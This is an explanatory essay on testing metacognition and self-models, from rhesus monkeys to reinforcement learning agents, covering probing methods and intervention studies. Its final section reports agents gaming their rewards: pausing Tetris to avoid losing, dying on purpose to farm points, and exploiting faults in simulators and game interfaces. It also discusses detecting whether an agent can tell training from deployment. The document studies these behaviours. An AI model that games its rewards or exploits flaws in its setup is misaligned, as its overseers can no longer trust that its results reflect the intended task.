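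In information-seeking tests, the subject can look again before it answers. Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?* describes research at Yale and Harvard in which rhesus monkeys sought information when they were ignorant, without being trained to do so. Results for rats are mixed. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often when the task required information located there than when it did not. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* describes a pilot study in which none of four rats sought information adaptively. An animal could also pass these tests by following the rule "keep looking until you see food", without monitoring what it knows.

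### How a learner can pass without monitoring itself

The blog post on the rats suggests they sorted the noises into three categories, pressing one lever for short noises, pressing the other for long ones, and declining when the noise was in between. A simple learner can acquire this habit by recording only the average reward each response has earned after each kind of sound.

Suppose the learner receives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.2 for declining. Its hearing is imprecise, so the same noise may seem short, middling or long on different trials. When a noise seems middling, each lever earns an average of 0, so the learner learns to decline. If it cannot decline, it presses a lever at random. The table uses invented percentages for two noises that are both actually short.

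| Length of noise | Seems short / middling / long | Declined | Accuracy when free to decline | Accuracy when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 95% / 5% / 0% | 5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 3.6 seconds | 40% / 50% / 10% | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The learner declines the hard noise more often, and when it cannot decline, its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on the hard noise but only 2.5 on the easy one. Foote and Crystal had taken these two results as evidence of metacognition. The learner's stored averages reflect how often it has been right, but it looks them up from the sound, just as it might look up the value of a red lever.

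In 2008 Smith, Beran, Couchman and Coutinho published simulations that need even less learning. In their model, the pull of each lever is strongest for the noise the animal learned it with and decays exponentially for other noises. Declining has a weak pull that is the same for every noise, because it always earns something. The response with the strongest pull wins. With x for how long the noise seems, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and with invented constants, the three pulls might be

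short = exp(−3x), long = exp(−3(1 − x)), decline = 0.3.

The short lever is the best choice when x is below 0.40, the long lever when x is above 0.60, and declining in between. As with the three categories, imprecise hearing then produces the gap between chosen and forced tests.

Crystal and Foote applied the same model to Hampton's monkeys by replacing the two curves with a single memory trace that fades over time. When the trace becomes weaker than the monkey's constant tendency to decline, the monkey declines. If it saw no picture, it has no trace and declines immediately. The psychologist Mike Le Pelley built a model from basic principles of associative learning that also reproduces the main results for the rats and for Hampton's monkeys.

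The 2008 simulations changed Crystal's mind about whether his own rats had shown metacognition. He now thinks researchers should assume an animal has ordinary memory and learning, and credit it with metacognition only if those cannot explain the data. He also asks supporters of metacognition to specify their theory as a computational model, so that its predictions can be tested against those of models that use only ordinary memory and learning.

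### Delayed feedback, transfer and choosing in advance

Smith, Beran and colleagues had already tried to prevent their monkeys from learning which response earned which reward. They delayed the feedback, scrambled its order and stopped directly rewarding the uncertainty response. The monkeys could no longer easily connect a particular stimulus with the result of declining it, so these experiments are good evidence against a learned third category. Crystal replies that the 2008 model can still explain the results, because its decline response doesn't depend on the stimulus. But in the original model, declining was always somewhat attractive because it earned a small reward. Without that reward, something else must make it attractive, such as the time an animal saves by skipping a hard trial.

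Tests of transfer check whether an animal still declines appropriately when the task changes. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that monkeys did so in several tests. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a thesis, describes six monkeys that had to remember which of four places held food. Two changes made the location harder to remember and one made it easier, and the monkeys adjusted their use of the decline response each time. Having learned to decline particular stimuli would not easily explain this. But the simple model predicts the same adjustment, because a change that weakens memory also weakens the trace in that model.

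Transfer between different kinds of task is a harder test. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown tested whether monkeys that used the decline response when judging what they saw could also use it when judging what they remembered. In the last experiment, the monkeys had to choose whether to decline before the test appeared, and they still responded differently to easy and hard trials. Brown concluded that monkeys may be able to use a general internal cue such as uncertainty, but called the evidence provisional.

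When an animal chooses whether to take a test before seeing it, nothing in the test display can prompt it to decline. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six macaques judged their memory accurately both before and during the test. Like Hampton's original experiment, this shows that the monkeys' choices depend on something inside them, but not whether they monitor it. Hampton (2019) thinks that some of this behaviour involves introspection on private mental states. In the 2008 model, the animal declines when its memory is too weak to produce a response stronger than the decline response, and no part of the animal has to measure the memory. Only Hampton's account implies a self-model that represents confidence.

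Some researchers also note that capuchin monkeys usually do worse than macaques on these tests, which would be odd if ordinary learning were enough to pass them. Crystal answers that failing a test does not show that an animal lacks the ability, and he cites later experiments in which capuchins used the uncertainty response more or less depending on the risk.

In *Play It Again*, Foote (2010) tried to separate the accounts by letting rats hear a noise again. She reasoned that a rat with metacognition would choose to repeat a hard noise mainly when it was performing badly, for example because its attention had lapsed. Forced repeats would often come when the rat was performing well, so its accuracy should be higher on those than on chosen repeats. Her rats showed this pattern, and her dissertation concluded that they had metacognition. But in a 2012 article with the same title, she and Crystal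 wrote that the results did not support this conclusion because other parts of the data contradicted it.

The evidence is much stronger for macaques than for rats because macaques have passed tests with several designs. An explanation in which macaques use a shortcut, rather than knowing what they know, would have to cover all of these tests, but the response-strength model is general enough to be a serious candidate.

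### An uncertainty estimate supplied by the designer

Engineers can easily give a reinforcement learning agent a number that measures uncertainty. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, describe one called meta-trust. The agent learns to predict future reward, and the program measures how much its prediction errors vary. Meta-trust rises by a small step when this variance is below its recent average and falls by a larger step otherwise. The program uses meta-trust to scale the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the agent. Zhang and colleagues report that, when they corrupted the reward signal, their method led to higher rewards and fewer failures late in training.

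The paper uses the term "self-doubt" only for a measure of how reliable training is. The researchers chose this measure, the rule for updating trust and the effect of trust on learning, so the agent's policy did not have to discover any of them. The policy also does not use trust when it chooses a move. The complete system, including the training program, monitors part of its own learning, but a test of the agent's metacognition should examine whether the agent learned to use information about its own state.

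An opt-out test alone would not show whether an RL agent knows what it knows, because RL trains an agent to choose whatever has earned the most reward in similar situations, much as the simple learner does with its three categories. An agent that practised with an opt-out would probably learn to decline hard trials even if it had no estimate of its own reliability. The tester therefore needs to freeze the agent's weights and use tasks that the agent has never had the option to decline.

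### Information seeking by trained agents

The evidence from RL agents without language is thin. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related experiment on vision-language models trained by RL. In one task, the agent lifts cups to find a hidden object and can answer at any time. Before each action, it writes down which answers it considers possible. The simulator is programmed with how the evidence relates to the answer, so it can calculate which answers are actually still possible.

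If an object is under one of four cups and the agent has lifted two without finding it, a guess has a 50% chance of being right. A reward based on the final answer would be the same for a lucky guess as for a well-supported answer. Sin and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent according to the evidence it had. In one example, lifting another cup scored about 0, while naming a cup scored about −7 whether or not the object was there.

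Before training, the models answered on 3–68% of turns where their own statement still listed several possibilities and the evidence was insufficient, depending on the model and task. After training, they did so on 0.1–2.2%. Yet their statements were not consistently more accurate, and each extra step gathered about as much evidence as before. Training had mainly improved control (using a belief to decide what to do) rather than monitoring (forming an accurate belief). A test that recorded only how often the agents answered too early could not have shown which of the two had improved.

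The simulator could calculate the same probabilities for an agent without language, and the tester could check whether the agent keeps lifting cups as long as the answer is uncertain. The tester should vary the number of cups and how much each one reveals, so that the agent can't learn a fixed number of lifts. Even then, the agent could respond to how many cups are still unlifted, which is a fact about the table, without representing its own knowledge. The test would be more informative if the tester hid the record of earlier lifts, so that the agent had to remember what it had seen, and interfered with its memory on some trials. If the agent rechecked cups mainly when its memory had failed, a fact about the table would no longer explain its behaviour.

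### A causal test that needs no words

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-phase design that would also work for the chip-placing network. The placer would pass a chip to a conventional tool and take a small penalty, instead of declining to answer a question.

In the first phase, the placer must lay out every chip and cannot decline. The tester uses the placer's activations to estimate how confident it is that each layout will be good. Estimating confidence in this phase keeps the option to decline from influencing the result.

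The second phase adds the option to decline. The tester then fits the equation

P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty),

where σ turns any number into a probability and the β values are fitted to the results. Difficulty needs an independent measure. Kumaran and colleagues used the success rate of one language model over 20 runs with the answers in different orders. For the placer, a tester could use the average results of other placers that started training with different random weights. If the placer declines only chips that all of them lay out badly, it may be responding to something visible in the chip, such as the number of macros. If β₁ remains large after accounting for difficulty, the placer also declines chips that are unusually hard for it in particular. This is much better evidence that it uses information about itself.

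In the third phase, the tester changes the confidence signal inside the network and keeps the chip the same. If the placer uses the signal, it should decline more often when the tester lowers it and less often when the tester raises it. Kumaran and colleagues derived their signal by comparing trials in which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with trials in which the preference was weak. Strengthening that signal might therefore reduce abstention directly, without changing confidence. They used a statistical analysis to separate this direct effect from the effect of confidence. A tester could avoid the problem by finding the signal in the first phase, when the placer cannot decline.

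In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models how confident they had to be before answering. The placer could similarly receive the penalty for declining as a numerical input that changes from chip to chip, and train on only some values. If it then declined at roughly the right rate for new values, that would be evidence that it compares its confidence with a flexible threshold.

A placer that passed all four phases would be monitoring its own processing, but it would not need a body model or any knowledge that it is a product of training. Its judgment that a layout will probably be bad means the same thing during training as it does when the chip is going to be manufactured.

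## Reading self-related information from a network's activations

The confidence test for the chip placer depends on finding a confidence signal in the network's activations. Researchers usually look for such signals with a probe. They have also used probes to look for an agent's position, its future moves and the side it is playing.

1. Freeze the trained agent's weights, let it act, and record its activations at every step.
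2. Label each moment with the variable of interest, such as which half of a maze the agent is in.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations, wₖ · h, for each possible label k and chooses the label with the largest sum.
4. Test the classifier on new episodes. Neighbouring moments in an episode are so alike that a test on the same episodes would overstate its accuracy.
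5. Train the same kind of classifier on the agent's raw input, and on the activations of an untrained network of the same design.
6. If the trained agent's activations give better results than both, change them and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

The classifier has to be small because a large one could compute the variable from any network that passes on a copy of its input. Even a small one can sometimes do this, so the comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network are very important. The table gives invented results for two variables.

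| What the classifier receives | Agent is in the left or right half | Agent will turn back within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives the commoner answer) | 60% | 54% |
| Raw input | 94% | 55% |
| Untrained network's activations | 93% | 56% |
| Trained network's activations | 95% | 80% |

The 95% is poor evidence that the agent has learned to represent its position, because the picture it receives already shows where it is. With 1,000 independent test moments, a difference of one percentage point could easily be luck. The 80% is much better evidence of a learned representation, since neither the picture nor an untrained network reveals whether the agent will turn back.

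### A Sokoban agent's plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. It solved 97.3% of new levels, and it solved more of the harder ones when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before starting, which suggests that it used the extra time to plan.

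The researchers labelled every square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was one of four directions or "never". The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers, so a linear probe that reads one square in one layer needs only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible values.

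The agent never returns to roughly four squares in five, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 80% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers calculated an F1 score for each answer. For "up", for example, F1 combines the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right with the share of true "up" squares that it identifies, and it is zero if the probe identifies none. The table gives the scores for the agent's next step onto a square.

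| Label | Third-layer activations | Raw input |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Up | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The probe on the raw input does almost as well as the probe on the network's activations for "never", and the two differ mainly on the directions. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because the raw-input probe saw only one square, while the network had combined information from across the board. When both probes could read a 3 × 3 patch, the averages rose to 0.90 for the activations and 0.46 for the raw input.

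To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers built levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short path, and one of its direction vectors to the activations for the first square of the long path. When they changed the third layer this way, the agent solved the level by the long path in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. A similar change to the planned route of a box worked in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. The box result was less convincing in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

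Interventions can also reveal where a network uses information, which probe accuracy does not. Bush and colleagues trained another agent with nine layers. The probes read its plans for the boxes slightly better in the eighth layer than in the sixth, but changing those plans worked much better in the sixth. The researchers suggest that the agent stores the plans in several layers and revises them in only one.

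The Sokoban agent therefore represents some of its own future actions and their effects, and uses this information to choose actions. That meets the definition of a self-model, at least for effects. But the plans for the boxes may have little to do with the agent itself. With the agent removed from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the routes later disappeared. A person could draw the same routes on a printed puzzle for somebody else to follow. The label for the agent's own steps is better evidence, though it too might describe the route of a figure on the board without marking that figure as the agent.

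The method gave weaker results in Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts. Bush and colleagues found little evidence of the step-direction label that had worked in Sokoban. After trying other labels, they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but with fairly low scores. They thought their labels only correlated with whatever the agent was using to plan. They reported no interventions for this game, so the result does not show that the agent used the information.

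### Position in houses and foraging grounds

Before the Sokoban study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) looked for maps in agents without sight or touch. The agents learned to reach a given point in simulated houses. At each step they received the goal's coordinates, and their own position and heading relative to where they started. In unfamiliar houses they succeeded 95.1% of the time, while agents without memory almost always failed.

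Decoding collisions is more informative here than decoding position, which the agents receive as an input, as the perspective-taking agents on a grid did. The agents had no touch sensor, but a linear classifier could tell from their memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy. Just 10 of the 3,072 units were enough for 96%. An agent can detect a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual, so the memory contained information about the effects of its own actions. The reported baseline was random guessing, at 50%. A harder baseline would be a classifier given the last action and the last two positions, which could probably also identify most collisions.

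The researchers also decoded maps of the open floor from the agents' memory. To test whether an agent could use this memory, they let one agent travel from a starting point to a goal, then transplanted its memory into a second agent. The second agent made the same journey much better than it would have without the transplant, and it also did better on the return journey. It took shortcuts that skipped the first agent's detours. This is good evidence that the memory guides navigation. But because a different agent could use it, much of the memory must have described the house rather than the agent that had explored it.

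In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had to keep track of their own position. In ForageWorld, a grid of 96 × 96 squares, the agents had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators while seeing only a window of 9 × 11 squares around them. A linear decoder applied to the 512 units of an agent's recurrent network could estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50–100 steps into the past and future, with less error than the baseline. Decoding in coordinates centred on the agent's body stayed at chance.

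The researchers interpret this as memory and planning that emerged without an explicit model of the world. However, they had also trained these agents to output their own position, and without this extra objective the decoder did no better than chance. Reward alone had therefore not produced a position code that the decoder could read. The agents trained without this objective also did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that a position code is useful over long distances. This evidence is less direct than evidence from intervening on the activations, because removing a training objective can change the whole network.

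The result for future positions may also have a simpler explanation. The baseline came from the average distance that the agents moved, and the agents often returned to their starting point. Suppose one coordinate of an agent's position always has the same spread, σ, and a correlation of ρ with its value 50 steps later. The typical distance moved along that coordinate (the root mean square) is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)),

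but the best linear prediction from the agent's current position has a typical error of

σ√(1 − ρ²).

If ρ is 0.5, the second value is 13% smaller. A decoder that reads only the current position could therefore beat such a baseline by predicting that the agent will drift back towards the start, even if the agent has no plan. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could test for this by comparing their decoder with one that receives the true current position.

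### "Mine" and "yours" on a game board

Board games offer a different self-related variable, the side a player is on. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the network learned by playing against itself and saw no human games. Most chess concepts describe the position, regardless of who is playing. AlphaZero's estimate of who will win also does not measure confidence in the metacognitive sense. A player can be certain that a position is lost, or think the chances are even without knowing whether that judgement is reliable.

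The clearest example of a network representing a player's own side comes from Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, and it did not learn to win. Non-linear probes could still read the state of the board from its activations, while linear probes did much worse. Changing the network's internal representation of the board also changed the moves it predicted.

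Earlier linear probes had failed when they tried to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes succeeded when the labels were instead "mine", "yours" and "empty", with "mine" meaning belonging to the side about to move.

| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
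|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 37% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Always choosing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for colour did only moderately better. Let m be +1 for a disc of the side about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if m × t is +1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe can add m and t but not multiply them, so it could not determine a disc's colour even if the network stored both numbers perfectly.

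Nanda and colleagues then changed a disc's owner in the network's activations by adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours". Judged against the altered board, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 2.72 errors without this change and 0.10 with it. The network therefore uses this code to choose legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features, which makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network.

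"Mine" refers to a role in the game, the side about to move, rather than to a lasting self. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the network alternates between the two sides, depending on how many moves it has received. A disc that is "mine" at one move becomes "yours" at the next if nobody captures it. This encoding is useful because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the side about to move.

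### When a position belongs to the agent

In a game with one avatar, such as Pac-Man, a probe for the agent's position and a probe for the yellow figure's position have the same labels. The network may need to track the figure for the same reason it needs to track the ghosts. Even if an intervention moves the figure's represented position and changes what the agent does, the network may be using that position only as a fact about the game, without representing the figure as itself.

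The game with several identical avatars can separate these possibilities. The tester trains a probe to identify the avatar the agent controls, using many episodes in which the controlled avatar varies, then transfers control from avatar A to avatar B mid-episode. If the probe keeps identifying A, the activations it reads probably represent an avatar that the agent identified earlier. If it switches to B, they track which avatar the agent controls. If it switches before the agent has any evidence of the transfer, the tester should suspect that the game leaked the answer.

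Unpredictable transfers matter because the Othello code would pass a version of this test with predictable ones. That code changes sides after every move, but the network can infer which side moves next from the number of moves so far.

The tester should then change the activations so that they mark the wrong figure as the agent's. Suppose the agent controls A, which is to the left of the goal, and B is to the right. The tester makes the activations mark B. If the agent uses this code to steer, it should now press "left", which would bring B to the goal if the agent controlled B, but instead sends A away from it. After a few more moves, the agent should detect that A is responding to its commands and correct the code, unless the tester keeps changing it. This behavior would be much better evidence of a location self-model than any accuracy score for position.

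Cutting the agent's control altogether gives less specific evidence. Ye disconnected a small predictive network's action from the signal it had been changing and ran the network for another 2,000 steps. It recovered to 74.8% of its original prediction accuracy. A second network, whose "actions" had been random noise with similar statistics, recovered to only 57.2%. Ye interprets the difference as a sign, though not a decisive one, that the first network had implicitly separated its own effects from the rest of the world. The result shows that the networks had learned different things, but it would take a probe and an intervention to show whether the first one represented its effects separately.

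### Agents with a learned simulator

Some agents are much easier to test for self-related information. MuZero, for example, is model-based. It uses a learned model of its environment to search through possible actions before it acts. An engineer can give the model one state with two different actions and compare the predictions. If only one figure's predicted position depends on the action, the model contains information about which figure the agent controls. The engineer can also give it the same situation early and late in an episode to see whether its predictions depend on the time left.

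Not every simulator makes self-related information directly readable. MuZero's model predicts rewards, promising moves and the likely outcome rather than pictures of the next state, so finding a figure's position in it would still require a probe. An engineer who finds a prediction in the simulator also has to show that the agent acts on it.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a useful control for testing whether a system uses its self-model. The system makes 80 experimental changes to itself, 24 singly and 56 in pairs, and learns to predict the consequences of pairs it has not tried. It then has to choose the pair that will do the least damage. The full version chooses by its predictions. A comparison version has the same history, self-model and predictions, but ignores the predictions and makes a choice that was fixed at random beforehand. If the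 full version chooses better, the difference must come from using the predictions. A third version adds up the effects of the single changes, which tests whether the learned self-model is better than simple addition. The engineers decide whether the predictions control the choice, so even a clear success would not show that a system can learn to consult its self-model without being built to do so.

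An agent without a separate simulator may still model its environment implicitly. Bush and colleagues think the Sokoban agent's codes for steps and pushes act as such a model, and some theorists propose extracting one from an agent's behaviour alone. A designer therefore can't rule out a self-model just by leaving out the component that would normally hold it.

### Why a failed probe does not show absence

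A probe can find only the variable the tester has labelled, and only in a form the probe can read. In the Othello study, the same activations gave 75% accuracy with one set of labels and 99.6% with another. In the Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the ones for individual squares, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw input. The agent did represent its future actions, but organised them by place rather than by time, so a tester who had tried only these probes might have concluded that it did not represent them.

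AI research agents also have difficulty choosing the right label. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave such agents the trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, but withheld the original findings. Du and Chung's own system recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, and did better on probing than on interventions. Four rival setups recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Records from the rival setups suggest that they chose unsuitable variables early on, which spoiled the later experiments.

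One partial solution is to search for concepts without naming them first, as *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) does in AlphaZero. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that could explain AlphaZero's choices in complex chess positions, and kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent. They then turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. The search could find only concepts that a sparse linear vector can represent. The vectors also come without labels, so a tester who found one in the chip placer would still have to work out whether it described the chip or the placer.

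The controls needed to test for a self-related variable can differ from case to case. For example, the Sokoban agent's input contains no clock, but decoding the number of steps left in an episode would not prove that the agent had learned to count. Boxes tend to reach their targets as a level goes on, so the board itself is a rough clock. The activations of an untrained recurrent network may also change steadily over time, because the network carries its state from one step to the next. The tester would need to compare identical boards at different times and subtract the decoding accuracy obtained from an untrained network.

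The main difficulty in probing for the placer's training situation is getting the right recordings. A probe for whether a chip is for practice or manufacture needs examples of both. If the chips for manufacture are larger, the probe may learn to detect size instead. The tester therefore has to present the same chips in both conditions and change only a cue that the placer might use to tell the conditions apart, such as the format of the input file. If the probe then fails, the placer may not represent the difference, or the tester may have chosen the wrong cue.

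## Agents that exploit time limits, resets and simulator faults

Some agents take risks just before an episode ends, die on purpose, or exploit errors in the software that simulates their world. An agent can learn to exploit the conditions of its training without representing them as training, so this behaviour does not by itself show that the agent represents its own training situation. The inference is tempting because a person who did these things in a video game would know that it was a game, and because behaviour is easier to observe than activations.

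### Why the number of steps left matters

Designers usually stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how this affects what an agent learns. With k steps left, the agent can still collect

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ,

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a state s is the average of G when the agent starts there and follows its policy. Since the sum stops after k rewards, this value depends on the time left as well as on the state, and the full notation is v(s, k).

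In one of their examples, the agent drives a car in a slow queue and earns 1 for reaching an exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one place 50% of the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. A crash ends the episode. The table gives the chance of reaching an exit one place ahead if the agent makes the best choice at every step after the first.

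| Steps left | Stay in the queue first | Overtake first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

With two steps left, for example, staying gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 and overtaking gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The agent should therefore overtake only on the last step. When Pardo and colleagues gave an agent the time left as an input, it learned to adjust its risks to the time and the distance. They also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. When it was also given the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, though it would have fallen if the episode had continued.

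If an agent cannot see how much time is left, states that differ only in that time look the same to it. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns nothing while it waits and can jump once. The jump earns 1, but the agent then loses 1 at every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the last step gives a total of 1, while jumping on the first gives 1 − 9 = −8. An agent with neither a clock nor a memory cannot tell these steps apart, so its best policy is never to jump.

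A hidden clock also interferes with learning. Many RL programs use bootstrapping, which updates the estimated value of one state from the estimated value of the next. After a reward r and a new state s′, the program moves its estimate towards a target, which is r + γv(s′) if the episode continues and r if it ends. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it could walk forever, the value of walking would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. In mid-episode the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but at the time limit it is only 1. The robot may be in the same posture both times, so the program learns an average of the two targets.

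If the task really ends at the time limit, the agent needs to observe how much time remains. If the limit is only a convenience for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at the cut-off too, so that the target stays at 100 unless the robot falls. With this correction, a Hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

This correction also benefits a restricted system because it removes the reward for knowing when a training episode will end. An agent that does receive the clock uses it to choose actions, but need not represent why the episode ends or that another will follow.

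### Clocks that agents make for themselves

If the time limit never changes, an agent can track it without a clock by counting steps from the start. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained a recurrent agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. It also kept time on other videos, including a blank one, so it wasn't relying on the images. The activity of most units in its recurrent layer rose and fell once every four steps.

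An agent may not need a memory to keep time. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), agents saw two flashes on a screen and then had to wait for as long as the gap between them. A recurrent agent could also reproduce gaps that had not occurred in training, which suggests it had learned a general rule. An agent without memory learned the task too, though less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path and used its position on the path to track the time. A designer therefore can't rule out timekeeping by leaving out both the clock and the memory.

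An agent can also time its actions well without estimating how long to wait. In *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), an agent puts an onion in an oven with a hidden timer and earns a reward for delivering the soup. It can succeed by checking the oven at every step, so the researchers recorded when it began the unbroken series of checks that ended with the soup coming out. A series that starts close to the cooking time is evidence of an internal estimate. Recurrent agents with enough memory timed their checks this way, while an agent without memory showed little ability to do so.

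None of these agents had to represent an episode. A network may represent an episode limit in the same way as a cooking time, so finding an internal clock does not show whether it tracks the end of the episode or an event within the task.

### Pausing, dying and scoring faults

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy described a program that plays Nintendo games by trying button presses in an emulator and choosing those with the most promising results. In *Tetris* it stacked the blocks badly and then, just before losing, paused the game indefinitely. The emulator computed the consequences of each option, and pausing was the one that avoided the loss, so the program did not need a concept of defeat.

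*Back to Basics* (2018) reports two exploits in *Q\*bert*, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. The researchers used an evolution strategy, which makes many randomly altered copies of a network, lets each play, and combines the changes that scored best. One agent repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. It lost a life each time, but the points for killing the enemy earned it another. The researchers had let episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Another agent completed the first level in a way that stopped the game from advancing, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million.

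Agents also learn to die in *Road Runner*, where a coyote chases the player. According to *Trial without Error* (2017), dying at a precise moment makes the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scores more points than on the harder second level. The reset is part of the game, and for the agent death is a way back to those points, though the behavior looks like deliberate use of a reset.

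### Faults in simulated physics

Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected cases in which evolved programs or creatures exploited their simulators. Karl Sims, for example, evolved swimming creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator used Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speed as constant within each one. For a part that swings like a mass on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

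1 + (hω)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the part swings. If hω is 0.1, the energy doubles in about 70 steps. If the part swings three times as fast, it doubles in about eight. Some of Sims's creatures propelled themselves at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

Another simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Evolution produced very small creatures, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, and the creatures vibrated across the floor. The exploit depended on the body's shape, so no controller had to represent the fault.

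Reinforcement learning agents also exploit simulator faults. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes two teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" over the hiders' fort, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall.

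In the war game *StarCraft II*, agents exploited the software that connected them to the game. They left the area where they controlled their army, and the game's own program took over and fought well for them. Dharna and colleagues conclude that RL algorithms do not distinguish a simulated world from the software around it. To exploit this software, an agent would only need to learn that crossing a certain line led to victory.

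A simulator that is itself a neural network can also have faults that an agent exploits. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to avoid fireballs inside a learned imitation of the game *Doom*. It learned to move in ways that kept the imitation's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy fails in the real game. Training did not reward the controller for learning a second policy for the real game, so its exploit is not evidence that it could distinguish the imitation from the real game.

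### Three explanations and how to test them

Training may have given the agent a reflex, a fixed response to certain observations. The agent may instead have learned a regularity, such as "ramps vanish in that corner" or "everything stops after 100 steps", and use it to choose actions. Or it may represent that it is in a bounded, artificial run whose losses will disappear at the reset. Only the last of these implies that the agent has a self-model of the training situation.

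| Test | Reflex | Learned regularity | Representation of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently move the limit from 100 to 150 steps | Keeps taking its final risk near step 100 | Starts near step 100, then shifts towards 150 | Also starts near step 100, then shifts |
| Move the fault elsewhere | Repeats the old movements | Stops when they fail, and resumes after finding the new place | May search for faults before finding one |
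| Give it a new task with the same reset rule | Takes no suitable final risk | Does so only if the new task resembles the old one | Does so in the first few episodes |

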